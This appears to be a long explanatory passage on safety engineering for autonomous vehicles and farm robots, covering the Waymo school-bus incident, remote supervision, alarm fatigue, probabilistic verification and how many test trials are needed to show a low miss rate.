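On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus, asked a person for help, got the wrong answer and drove past the bus. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the preliminary account.

The bus had stopped at about 7.55 am to pick up children on a street with no central divider. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were extended. Texas law requires drivers to stop in this situation. The Waymo, which had nobody aboard, was coming the other way and stopped first. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

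The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus in the meantime. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove on while the stop arms were still out. A car behind it did the same. Nobody was hurt.

Waymo had already recalled its software because its cars had passed school buses. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company attributed the problem to a feature that keeps its cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. After a change in how the software predicted other vehicles' behaviour, a car that had stopped for a school bus might move off because the software classified it as blocking the bus. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November 2025.

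The Austin car passed the bus eight weeks later, and the recall report does not mention remote assistance. Correcting the car's own reasoning would not have prevented a person from giving a wrong answer. The NTSB has not determined the probable cause or explained why the agent answered "No".

NHTSA opened a "recall query" in November 2026 to examine whether the fix worked. The Straits Times reported that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. The Austin school district had documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then continued while a student was crossing. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The agency also wants to identify what caused the later incidents, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis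 are still running school bus stop signs*. Its findings matter for deferral because they may show how many of those incidents involved a remote agent. The trade magazine School Bus Fleet reported that a US Senate investigation has separately raised concerns about how robotaxi companies use these agents.

### What a question needs

The Austin car was in a good position to wait because it was already stopped, the law required it to stay there, and waiting had almost no downside. To be in a similar position, the orchard machine has to stop and switch off its cutter before it asks its supervisor. If it kept moving at half a metre per second during a 24-second wait, it would travel 12 metres and pass the shape long before the answer came. The machine must never treat a lack of reply as permission to continue.

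The supervisor needs more than the image the classifier could not classify reliably. A few seconds of video from before the stop may show an arm moving, and a second camera may show what is behind the leaves. A microphone and loudspeaker would let the supervisor talk to anyone there. Video is almost essential for a school bus, because a still image could show a flashing light at a moment when it is off.

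The supervisor also needs a way to admit uncertainty. Suppose a supervisor who can answer only "person" or "branch" misses 5% of people, so that asking is never worthwhile if the machine resumes full speed after "branch". A third button, "can't tell", would keep the machine stopped. If the supervisor pressed it for most of the people they would otherwise have missed, the miss rate might fall to 1%, though they might also press it for a tenth of branches. Asking would then be the best action when the probability of a person is between about 1.0% and 4.6%. The extra button adds a loss of one unit per branch.

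A supervisor's answer can also go out of date. If the supervisor identifies the shape in a picture as a branch, a worker may still have walked up to the machine since the camera took the picture. The supervisor's permission to move should therefore expire quickly, like the classifier's, and never switch off the bumper or the lidar zones.

Finally, the robot should check the answer against its own evidence. A car that has good evidence of flashing lights shouldn't dismiss it because one person disagrees. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the Austin car's software gave a 90% chance that the bus's signals were active, and that agents overlook active signals one time in 100. After an agent answers "No", the chance that the signals are active is still about 8%. If passing a loading bus carried a 1 in 100,000 risk of a serious injury, valued at $1.42 million as before, driving on would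 have an expected cost of about $1.17. Waiting another 30 seconds would cost 17 cents of a passenger's time, if there were a passenger.

The check can require more evidence for a "no" than for a "yes", because wrongly passing a school bus is worse than waiting unnecessarily. A single "yes" is enough to keep the car waiting. Before acting on a "no", the software could require a second agent to agree, or require the car's cameras to show the stop arms folded. As with repeated looks, a second agent helps less if both agents see the same poor image.

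### Supervision under EU law

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, makes some of these needs legal requirements from 20 January 2027. It covers autonomous mobile machinery, which would include the orchard machine. Where relevant, such a machine must have a "supervisory function" that lets a supervisor receive information from it remotely.

The supervisor may use the supervisory function only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. The function must allow these actions only when the supervisor can see the area where the machine moves and works, directly or through a device such as a camera, and when the protective devices are working. The information the supervisor receives must show fully and accurately what the machine is doing and where it is, and must alert the supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations that require intervention.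 The machine must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive.

If a supervisor replies "branch" and the orchard machine starts moving again, the supervisor has in effect started it remotely. A cropped photograph of one shape is therefore probably not enough to base the reply on, because it doesn't show the rest of the working area. The regulation doesn't limit how many machines one person may supervise or set a minimum accuracy for their answers. A maker could comply with a supervisor who sees the whole working area but misses 5% of people. In the orchard, that error rate is too high for the machine to resume full speed when the supervisor answers "branch".

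### Alarms that are usually false

A duty to alert the supervisor can also defeat its purpose if most of the alerts are false. Suppose a robot meets a person in 1 of every 1,000 encounters, detects 99% of people and raises a false alarm for 2% of everything else. Over 100,000 encounters, it raises 99 real alarms and 1,998 false ones, so about 1 alarm in 21 is real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

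People respond less often to alarms that are often false. In a 1995 experiment, James Bliss and colleagues interrupted volunteers with alarms during a demanding task. Depending on the group, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true, and about nine in ten volunteers responded at roughly the rate at which their alarms were true. If a supervisor did the same with 1 true alarm in 21, they would ignore the alarm for about 94 of the 99 people. However, that rate is well below the lowest one the experiment tested, and a supervisor who knows that a life may be at stake will probably do better than a volunteer in a laboratory.

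Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) found a related problem in people who do look carefully. Volunteers searched for tools in cluttered images similar to luggage X-rays. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The orchard machine's doubtful shapes also have a 1% chance of being a person. The supervisor's task is easier because the machine marks the shape in question, but if the machine goes to full speed when the supervisor answers "branch", asking is worthwhile only if the supervisor's miss rate is below about 3.2%. A maker who measured the miss rate with a set of pictures in which half show people would probably get a figure that is much too low.

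Christopher Wickens and colleagues, however, studied recorded warnings of possible mid-air conflicts at American air traffic control centres in 2009. Nearly half of the warnings were false, yet controllers at the centres with more false warnings were no slower or less likely to respond to real ones. The controllers had their own radar displays and had often begun to act before the warning came. False alarms may therefore do less harm when people are already following the situation independently. A supervisor who sees a picture only when a machine stops cannot do this.

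Airports deal with rare targets by occasionally inserting images of fake weapons into the pictures that security screeners see. A grower's software could do the same with recordings of volunteers in the trees. The supervisor would then see people more often, and the grower could measure how often the supervisor misses them. If the supervisor missed none of 300 such recordings, the grower could claim with 95% confidence that the supervisor misses fewer than 1% of people like these. The software must show the right answer straight after each test, so that nobody sends help in response to a recording or gets used to treating real people as tests.

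### Warning the people nearby

A bystander may end the uncertainty faster than any supervisor could, by stepping away or shouting. But a warning works only if the person perceives it, understands it and has time and room to act.

Sound reaches people who are facing the other way, but it may not reach a worker who is deaf, wears ear protection or is standing next to a running engine. A flashing light works in noise but is easy to miss in bright sun or from behind a tree trunk. Using both reaches more people than using either alone. Speech can give instructions, such as which way to move, but only to listeners who know the language, and many orchards employ seasonal workers from several countries. Young children may hear a warning and walk towards it.

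At full speed, the orchard machine has only two seconds between first outlining the shape and having to brake. Suppose a worker needs one second to notice a horn, one to work out where the machine is and one to step clear. The machine then has to start braking before it can detect whether the warning worked. A worker on a ladder needs longer, and a sudden horn could make him fall.

Sounding a warning at full speed is a poor substitute for slowing down. If a shape has a 1% chance of being a person, a horn would have to get at least 94% of workers out of the way for continuing at full speed to be the better choice. The machine can also sound the horn while it slows down, and for continuing to be better than that, the horn would have to get about 99% of workers out of the way.

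Besides slowing down, the machine should warn people early, because a warning does little harm. Suppose a beep at a branch causes 0.1 units of harm through annoyance, and a beep at a worker halves the harm of passing him slowly, from 500 to 250. The machine should then beep whenever the chance of a person is above 0.04%. *Monitoring RAS operation*, by Wang, Wang and colleagues, recommends a much higher threshold for a factory robot. Its system uses an overhead camera and triggers a warning or a slowdown when the outlines of the worker and the robot come close together or overlap. For the sake of safety, it discards every detection with a confidence below 80%. If the software gives a 70% chance that a worker is there, it issues no warning unless a later image raises the figure. The cut-off removes false alarms, but the orchard machine should stop for a shape that is 40 times less likely to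 be a person. Wang and colleagues caution that industry should not rely on the method as its only safeguard.

The 0.1 units may understate the harm of beeping whenever the probability that a shape is a person exceeds 0.04%. About 198 of the 200 doubtful shapes are branches, so the crew in the next row would hear roughly 99 needless beeps for every useful one and might stop listening. A beep that gets louder or faster as the probability rises would reserve the most insistent sound for cases where somebody is probably there.

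A steady light or tone that runs whenever the cutter is on doesn't depend on the detector, so it can warn a worker the detector missed. In the earlier example, a detector that overlooked 5% of people added about 1,000 units per 1,000 shapes. A steady warning that got half of these people out of the way would save about 500 units, as much as lowering the detector's miss rate to 2.5%. *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (2025) treats this as a design choice between a better, more expensive detector and a more elaborate warning system. The warning is probably cheaper, but people get used to a constant signal, so its benefit may shrink over a season.

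Some of the robots in MeSAPro, a British project on farm robot safety, treat crops with ultraviolet light, which can injure eyes and skin. Under one of the project's policies, a robot that detects a person more than seven metres away both stops the treatment and gives a warning. The distance provides some margin. If they start seven metres apart, a robot moving at 1 metre per second and a person walking towards it at 2 would meet after 2.3 seconds, or after 3.5 if the robot stops at once.

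An early warning is useful for ultraviolet light because people can't see it and the injury depends on how long they are exposed. Someone who hears the alarm can leave before receiving a harmful dose. The robot also switches the lamp off without waiting to see whether they leave, which protects workers who don't hear the alarm. The orchard machine could follow the same order, stopping its blade and then sounding its horn. MeSAPro's modelling also suggested that a robot with robust perception can still hurt people who have not learned how to behave around it, which is a reason to train workers as well as detectors.

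### Whether the warning worked

A robot can learn from how people react to its signal. *Toward Safe and Efficient Human–Robot Interaction via Behavior-Driven Danger Signaling* (Hosseinzadeh, Sinopoli and Bobick, 2021) presents a planner built around this idea. In its example, a self-driving car flashes its headlights at a pedestrian and watches what the pedestrian does.

The planner assumes that the pedestrian chooses each step to minimise

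G + β × D

where G is low for steps that lead to the pedestrian's destination and D is high for steps that lead close to the car. The number β is 1 if the person is aware of the danger and acts on it. It is 0 if they haven't noticed the car, are careless, or expect the car to keep clear. The car switches its signal on when its limit on the chance of a collision begins to restrict its plans. It then updates its estimate of β from the pedestrian's movements and chooses between stopping, half speed and full speed.

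Suppose the car starts with a 50% chance that the pedestrian is aware, that 80% of aware pedestrians slow down after a flash, and that 10% of unaware ones slow down anyway. If the pedestrian slows down, the chance that they are aware rises to 89%. If not, it falls to 18%, and the car should plan for them to keep walking. The method can be wrong when someone pauses for another reason, such as to check a phone. Hosseinzadeh and colleagues tested it only in simulation, with an adult pedestrian whose movements followed their model.

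Their car has also already identified the other party as a person. In the orchard, a shape that doesn't react may be a branch or a worker who hasn't heard the horn. Suppose 70% of workers visibly react to it, and wind makes 1% of branches seem to. A reaction raises the chance that the shape is a person from 1% to about 41%, so the machine should stop. No reaction lowers it only to about 0.3%, so the machine should continue slowly. Using the horn this way reduces the expected loss per shape from 5.99 to about 2.6, even if nobody moves out of the way, which makes it nearly as useful as another look.

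A lack of reaction to the horn would justify full speed only if about 99% of workers reacted visibly when they heard a horn or should have heard one. A horn is unlikely to get that response from people who wear ear protection and have both hands in a tree. The workers who don't react are also the least likely to step aside, so the machine has to be able to stop for them without their help.

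## Testing the whole system instead of the classifier

A detector's miss rate doesn't show how often a robot endangers people. Suppose testers photograph people at evenly spaced distances up to four metres. Detector D finds everyone within two metres and nobody beyond. Detector E finds half of the people at every distance and always misses the same half. Both have a miss rate of 50%. The orchard machine needs one metre to stop when travelling at one metre per second, so it stops for everyone with a metre to spare if it uses D, but drives into half of them if it uses E.

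Precision and accuracy count every false alarm equally, whatever its effect. Mistaking a branch straight ahead for a person stops the robot, while mistaking a post in the next row for one causes no delay. To find out how often people are in danger, testers also have to consider the robot's speed, its brakes and how its controller responds to each detection.

### From a confusion matrix to a chance of stopping

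Badithela and colleagues calculate this for a car that approaches a stretch of pavement. The pavement holds a pedestrian, some other object or nothing, and whatever is there stays still. The road is a row of 65 cells, and the pavement adjoins cell 57. The car has three rules to follow:

- If there is a pedestrian, it must stop at cell 56.
- If there is no pedestrian, it must not stop at cell 56.
- It must not stop anywhere before that.

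They write the rules in linear temporal logic, a notation for what must always, or eventually, be true. The second rule becomes

□ (object = pedestrian ∨ ¬(position = 56 ∧ speed = 0))

which means that at every step either the object is a pedestrian or the car is not standing at cell 56.

The calculation has four steps.

1. Take the confusion matrix, which gives the chance C(y, x) that the detector reports class y when the true class is x.
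2. Take the controller, which turns each report into a change of speed. After "object" the car slows by one unit, down to a speed of 1. After "empty" it speeds up by one unit, up to its maximum. After "pedestrian" it follows a plan for stopping at cell 56.
3. Build a Markov chain, a list of states with a probability for each move between them. A state here is the car's position and speed. The probability of moving from state s to state s′ is the sum of C(y, x) over all the reports y that make the controller take that move. Each true object needs its own chain.
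4. Multiply the probabilities along each possible path, and add up the results for all the paths that obey the rules. A program called a model checker does this for chains with very many states.

Their first confusion matrix describes a poor detector, which reports a pedestrian as "pedestrian" 10 times in 15, as "object" twice and as "empty" three times. A car with a top speed of 1 can stop in a single step, so only the detector's last report matters, and the car stops correctly for a pedestrian 67% of the time.

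A car that starts at speed 10 must slow down at each of ten steps to stop at cell 56. The detector's first nine reports can be "pedestrian" or "object", since both make the car slow down, but the tenth has to be "pedestrian". The chance of getting such a sequence is (12/15)⁹ × 10/15, or about 8.9%. (The paper prints 0.895, apparently a misplaced decimal point.) Both cases use the same detector and differ only in speed.

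Neither figure is a collision rate, because the pedestrian is on the pavement and a car that stops two cells early breaks a rule without hurting anyone.

### A two-step example

The same method works for the orchard machine. Suppose the machine gets two looks at a shape before reaching it. On each look, it reports "person" for 90% of people and 5% of branches, as with the extra look described earlier. The machine has three speeds: full, slow and stopped. It moves down one speed after a "person" report and up one after a "branch" report, but once stopped, it stays stopped.

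If the robot starts at full speed and the shape is a person, it stops only if the classifier reports "person" twice, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. It arrives slowly if the classifier reports "branch" and then "person", which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.9 = 9%. In the remaining 10% of cases, the second report is "branch" and the robot arrives at full speed. The table also gives the results for a slow start.

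| True object | Starting speed | Stopped on arrival | Slow on arrival | Full speed on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Full | 81% | 9% | 10% |
| Person | Slow | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Branch | Full | 0.25% | 4.75% | 95% |
| Branch | Slow | 5% | 4.75% | 90.25% |

Starting slowly makes the machine ten times less likely to reach a person at full speed, although recall is 90% either way. For a shape with a 1% chance of being a person, applying the loss table to the speed on arrival gives an expected loss of about 10.6 with a fast start and 2.1 with a slow one, before adding the time the slow start takes.

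The example also shows why a single confusion matrix can mislead. Suppose recall is 60% on the first look and 97% on the second, when the machine is closer. From a fast start, the machine then reaches 3% of people at full speed. If the figures are reversed, perhaps because a nearby worker doesn't fit in the camera's view, it reaches 40% at full speed. The average recall is 78.5% in both cases. Badithela and colleagues first used the same matrix at every distance. In a follow-up, they proposed a separate matrix for each range of distances, which is what the orchard machine needs.

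Multiplying the probabilities along a path also assumes that errors at successive steps are independent. If leaves hide a worker on both looks, the second report repeats the first, and the slow start loses its whole advantage. The machine reaches 10% of people at full speed from either start, and the expected loss is about 10.6 for both. Assuming independence would have led us to wrongly expect a tenfold improvement from the slow start.

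The error can also go the other way. If the fast car's first report never changed, the car would stop correctly for 67% of pedestrians instead of 8.9%, because it would have to be right only once instead of ten times. The calculation therefore has to include the overlap between looks, which testers can measure with volunteers as described earlier.

### Whether higher recall can be worse

Badithela and colleagues argue that maximising recall, the usual aim in designing safety systems, is not always the best way to satisfy the rules. They varied precision and recall together for a car with a top speed of 5. With higher recall and lower precision, the car was more likely to stop for a pedestrian but also more likely to stop for an object or an empty pavement, so no setting was best for all three cases.

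That result could simply come from counting a needless stop as a violation equal to a missed pedestrian. Their formulas can be used to check this for the car with a top speed of 1. The two detectors below are invented, and their precision is calculated assuming the three situations are equally common.

| Detector | Recall | Precision | Stops for a pedestrian | Avoids a needless stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
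| Cautious | 99% | 60% | 99% | 67% |
| Selective | 80% | 95% | 80% | 98% |

Suppose two of every 1,000 encounters involve a pedestrian. The cautious car then breaks a rule about 329 times and the selective car about 21 times. If every violation counts the same, the selective car looks far better, although it misses 20 times as many pedestrians.

If a missed pedestrian is as bad as 999 needless stops, the ratio in the orchard's loss table, the cautious car's total is about 349 and the selective car's is about 421, so the ranking reverses. But if only one encounter in 1,000 involves a pedestrian, the totals are about 340 and 221, and the selective car is better again. The totals are equal at about 1.6 pedestrians per 1,000 encounters.

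The conclusion therefore holds only in a weaker form. Maximising recall can be the wrong choice even when missing a person counts for a great deal, if people are rare enough and the extra recall adds enough false alarms. Counting all violations equally makes this seem true far more often than it is. With those two detectors, equal weighting favours the selective one until pedestrians appear in about 62% of encounters.

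The remedy is to assign each of the Markov chain's outcomes a loss from the loss table, so that each outcome has both a probability and a measure of how bad it is.

### Weighing errors by their effect on the plan

A Markov chain becomes hard to build when a robot meets many moving objects. Another approach is to score each perception error by how much it affects planning. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (Li and Yang, 2023) develops such a measure for self-driving cars whose planners choose the action with the highest expected utility. This is equivalent to choosing the action with the lowest expected cost, where cost is negative utility.

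The planner's choice between two actions depends only on the difference between their expected utilities. In one of Li and Yang's examples, a car two metres wide drives along the middle of a six-metre road. A traffic cone stands two to three metres left of the centre line, where the car will miss it, but the perception system places it zero to one metre left, in the car's way. Hitting the cone has a utility of −10, and braking hard has a utility of −5.

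With the cone's true position, driving on beats braking by 5, but with the reported position it loses by 5, so the car brakes unnecessarily. Li and Yang split the position error into a "planning-critical" part, which changes the difference between driving on and braking, and a "planning-invariant" part, which doesn't. The planning-critical part is a third of the squared error, and the planning-invariant part is two thirds.

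If the system had placed the cone between two and three metres to the right, the error would have been five metres instead of two. But the car would still have missed the cone, the difference would still have been 5, and none of the error would have been planning-critical. A score based only on distance would have ranked the two errors in the wrong order.

Earlier measures compared the path a car plans from its perception data with the path it would plan if that data were accurate. Li and Yang object that the amount the path changes is a poor guide to the harm. A car may make a large detour around a cone that isn't there, which wastes a few seconds. It may also misjudge where a real cone is, swerve only slightly as a result, and hit it. If the system wrongly reports a cone on each side of the car, the car may keep to the same path even though its planner now calculates a much higher risk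 for that path.

In the orchard, the extra expected loss from an error is a simple measure of the same kind. Suppose a shape has a 60% chance of being a person and the classifier gives 30%. The machine stops either way, so the error adds no loss. If the true chance is 5% and the classifier gives 1%, the error is smaller, but it makes the machine slow down when it should stop, which adds about 16 units.

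More recent work uses the planner during driving as well as evaluation. In *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026), for example, the robot looks more closely at places where a hidden object would change its plan.

All of these methods depend on the planner's costs being right. If Waymo's planner gave a utility pole a low damage score, a measure based on that planner would give little weight to a failure to detect the pole. Testers should therefore score perception errors with costs set by someone outside the planning team, and repeat the evaluation whenever the planner changes. They should also keep reporting plain recall for people, because errors in the costs can't distort it.

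### Models of farm robots and the people near them

Whether a person gets hurt depends on how they move as well as on the robot's perception and planning. Two groups have modelled this for the robots that treat strawberry plants with ultraviolet light. Both used PRISM, a model checker for systems that involve chance.

In *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment*, Adam, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied a robot moving from one row to the next. Their model has three parts that advance together: the robot, its detector and one person. The person may be more than seven metres away, between three and seven, or within three. They count an injury whenever the person gets within three metres while the robot is changing rows.

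A person determined to reach the robot always comes closer. A person aware of the danger has a 50% chance of moving into each of the two outer zones and a 30% chance of moving into the innermost. The detector also has fixed chances of detecting the person.

| Detector | Chance of detection beyond 7 metres | Chance of detection at 3–7 metres | Reported cut in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or broken | 0 | 0 | – |
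| Average | 40% | 70% | About 10 times |
| High-performance | 99% | 99% | About 100 times |

The probability of injury was above 10% without a working detector and above 1% with the average one. Training people also reduced the risk, but not to an acceptable level without a good detector.

These detection rates depend only on distance, so the model cannot represent a person hidden by the crop. Including such people could change its main result. Suppose 5% of people stay hidden until they are within three metres, and the high-performance detector cuts the risk for everyone else by a factor of 100. The remaining risk is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 6% of the original, which is a 17-fold cut. Adam and colleagues equate a 100-fold cut with the second of the four safety integrity levels that engineers use to grade protective systems, but a 17-fold cut reaches only the first.

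*Probabilistic model-checking of collaborative robots* (Guevara, Khalid and colleagues, 2024) presents the more detailed model from the MeSAPro project, whose warning policies came up earlier. It covers harvesting and transport as well as ultraviolet treatment, and distinguishes trained workers from visitors. In the model, a visitor keeps walking towards the robot until an alarm, a safety stop or a collision makes them aware of the danger. The risk is greatest when the robot changes rows, because it moves sideways and its sensors don't cover that direction.

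This model accounts for crops by using separate detection failure rates for the growing tunnels, where plants block more of the view, and the paths outside. However, it treats failures at different distances as independent. If the detector fails half of the time at each of three distances, the model predicts that one person in eight will approach unnoticed through all three. If the same plants hide the person throughout, the true figure is one in two.

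The two models also differ in what counts as a casualty. When the ultraviolet lamp is on, Guevara and colleagues count injuries up to seven metres away, so a person who stops five metres away may be a casualty in their model but safe in Adam and colleagues' model. Neither model measures how long the person was exposed, which largely determines the harm.

Guevara and colleagues' figures also give the probability of at least one injury during a whole task, such as treating five rows. If each row carried an independent 1% chance of injury, the probability would be 4.9% for five rows and 39% for fifty. A grower would therefore need to recalculate such a figure before applying it to a larger farm.

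The models are most useful for comparing designs under the same assumptions about people, such as a robot with a better detector against one with a louder alarm. They are much weaker at predicting how many people a robot will injure, because modelers mostly assume the chances that someone approaches or notices an alarm rather than measuring them.

### Tests with dummies and volunteers

A physical test replaces some of those assumptions with a real robot. The Agri-Robotics Regulatory Network (ARRNet), a British project, has written a sequence of three tests, which the University of Lincoln published in September 2025. The robot's detector first has to pass a test on recorded images. The robot then stands still in front of real people and dummies, and in the last test it has to stop or steer around them.

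ARRNet's *HRI* (2025), named after the abbreviation for human–robot interaction, sets out the second test. The robot stands on a straight path 10 to 20 metres long, in a setting such as a strawberry tunnel. Testers place a person, a dummy or an object such as a trolley or a cardboard box within view of its sensors, or move it across their view. The robot signals a detection with a light or a sound, and an observer records whether it did so, along with the time and the distance. The testers then change the distance, the angle, the lighting, the clothing and how much of the person is hidden. The result is

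detection rate = successful detections / total trials

The procedure is a clear improvement on testing with images alone, because it checks the robot's own sensors and reports a rate for each condition. However, a robot whose light was always on would score 100%, since the formula includes no trials with an empty path. ARRNet asks testers to note false detections, but these notes don't affect the rate.

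The dummies stand upright and are between 1.6 and 1.8 metres tall, and the people are adults, so the procedure doesn't require testing with children or anyone crouching. The light ranges from 100 to 1,000 lux, but direct sunlight can reach about 100,000 lux, and ultraviolet treatment takes place at night. The procedure sets no minimum number of trials and no pass mark.

ARRNet's *Safety* (2025) covers the third test, which checks whether the robot locates the obstacle and responds in time. Other European test centres take a similar approach. COVR's *Test Mobile Platform to Maintain a Separation Distance* measures the gap left after a farm robot stops for an object or a person standing in its path. In France, agrifoodTEF's *ARPA 4* places mannequins in front of a robot as it moves through artificial crop rows, and tracks the robot's position and speed with a laser. The final gap depends on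 the detector, the software delay and the brakes together, so measuring it comes much closer to what a worker in the row needs to know.

The French test follows ISO 18497, the international standard for highly automated farm machinery. An earlier draft of that standard required machines to reliably detect a barrel-shaped object. In 2016, Kim Steen and colleagues trained a neural network to find this barrel. In row crops, 99.9% of its detections were right, but it did not detect people in the same images. A machine with that camera system could have passed the test and still driven into a person.

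The barrel is a more reasonable test target for a laser scanner that stops for anything solid than for a classifier. Test objects for a classifier have to resemble people in whatever way the classifier recognises them, and the maker must not have trained it on the same dummies.

The 2024 edition of ISO 18497 has separate parts on obstacle protection and on verification. But a test with a standard obstacle in a prepared row covers only a small part of what happens on a farm. To test in working fields, researchers need to know exactly where each person was, which is harder to determine outdoors. *Mobile Ground-Truth 3D Detection Environment for Agricultural Robot Field Testing* (2025) describes portable equipment for measuring those positions.

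### How many trials are enough

By the rule of three used earlier, testers need about 300 independent trials (exactly 299) without a miss to claim with 95% confidence that a robot misses fewer than 1% of people. At two minutes each, the trials take about ten hours.

A good robot may still fail the test. A robot with a true miss rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of finishing 299 trials without a miss. Testers can get the same assurance, and be fairer to the maker, by running more trials and allowing a few misses.

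| Trials | Misses allowed | Chance of passing if the true miss rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if it is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 22% | 74% |
| 473 | 1 | 32% | 92% |
| 773 | 3 | 46% | 99% |

The testers have to choose the row before they start. If a maker can repeat a failed test, a robot that misses 1% of people has a 40% chance of passing the 299-trial version at least once in ten attempts. A regulator should therefore ask for the results of every attempt.

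The 1% also applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. If the 299 trials cover 30 combinations of distance, light, clothing and posture, each combination gets about ten. Ten trials without a miss support only the claim that the miss rate is below about 26%. A robot that misses one crouching worker in ten would still have about a 35% chance of detecting the worker in all ten crouching trials. Showing a rate below 1% for every combination would take almost 9,000 trials.

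Three hundred trials with one volunteer in one spot also provide much weaker evidence than trials with 300 different people in different trees, because the robot may succeed or fail every time for the same reason. In a planned trial, the volunteer walks where the testers ask, on a dry day, in front of a robot with clean lenses. The trial doesn't show how the robot responds when a worker drops a tool and reaches under the machine for it, or how it performs in mud, with worn brakes or after the next software update.

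Even a true miss rate of 1% may be too high. If the orchard machine meets two people a day, it would miss one person every 50 working days on average. Whether that person gets hurt would depend on the blade guard, the bumper and the machine's speed. Testers can examine each of these separately, in far fewer trials than they would need to show that the detector alone is safe enough.

### A braking rule that also tests for false alarms

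Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which the US regulator NHTSA issued in 2024, includes tests for both mistakes. It requires automatic emergency braking on new cars and light trucks. In the pedestrian tests, the car approaches adult and child mannequins that stand in its lane, walk along it or cross it, and it must stop without touching them. In one test, a child mannequin comes out from behind parked cars. Several other tests are run in both daylight and darkness.

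Two further tests check for needless braking. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks, which can register on radar as an obstacle. In the other, it drives between two parked cars. The car travels at 80 km/h in both, and its system must not add more than 0.25 g of braking. A system that braked for everything would pass the pedestrian tests but fail the steel plate test. These pairs of tests are close to Badithela and colleagues' first two rules, applied to a real car.

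But two situations can't represent everything a car might mistake for an obstacle, and a maker knows both in advance. The pedestrian tests have the same limit. A car that brakes in time on 95% of runs has a 60% chance of passing ten independent runs in a row. The tests can reveal a system that can't do the task at all, but they can't show that the miss rate is below 1%.

The 2024 rule gave most makers until September 2029 to comply. The main US carmakers' association challenged it in court in January 2025, arguing that the requirements were not practicable with available technology. The rule doesn't apply to farm machines, but a farm test could copy its structure at little expense. For each run in which the machine approaches a volunteer among the branches, testers could add several in which it approaches only branches, and record how often it stops in each case.
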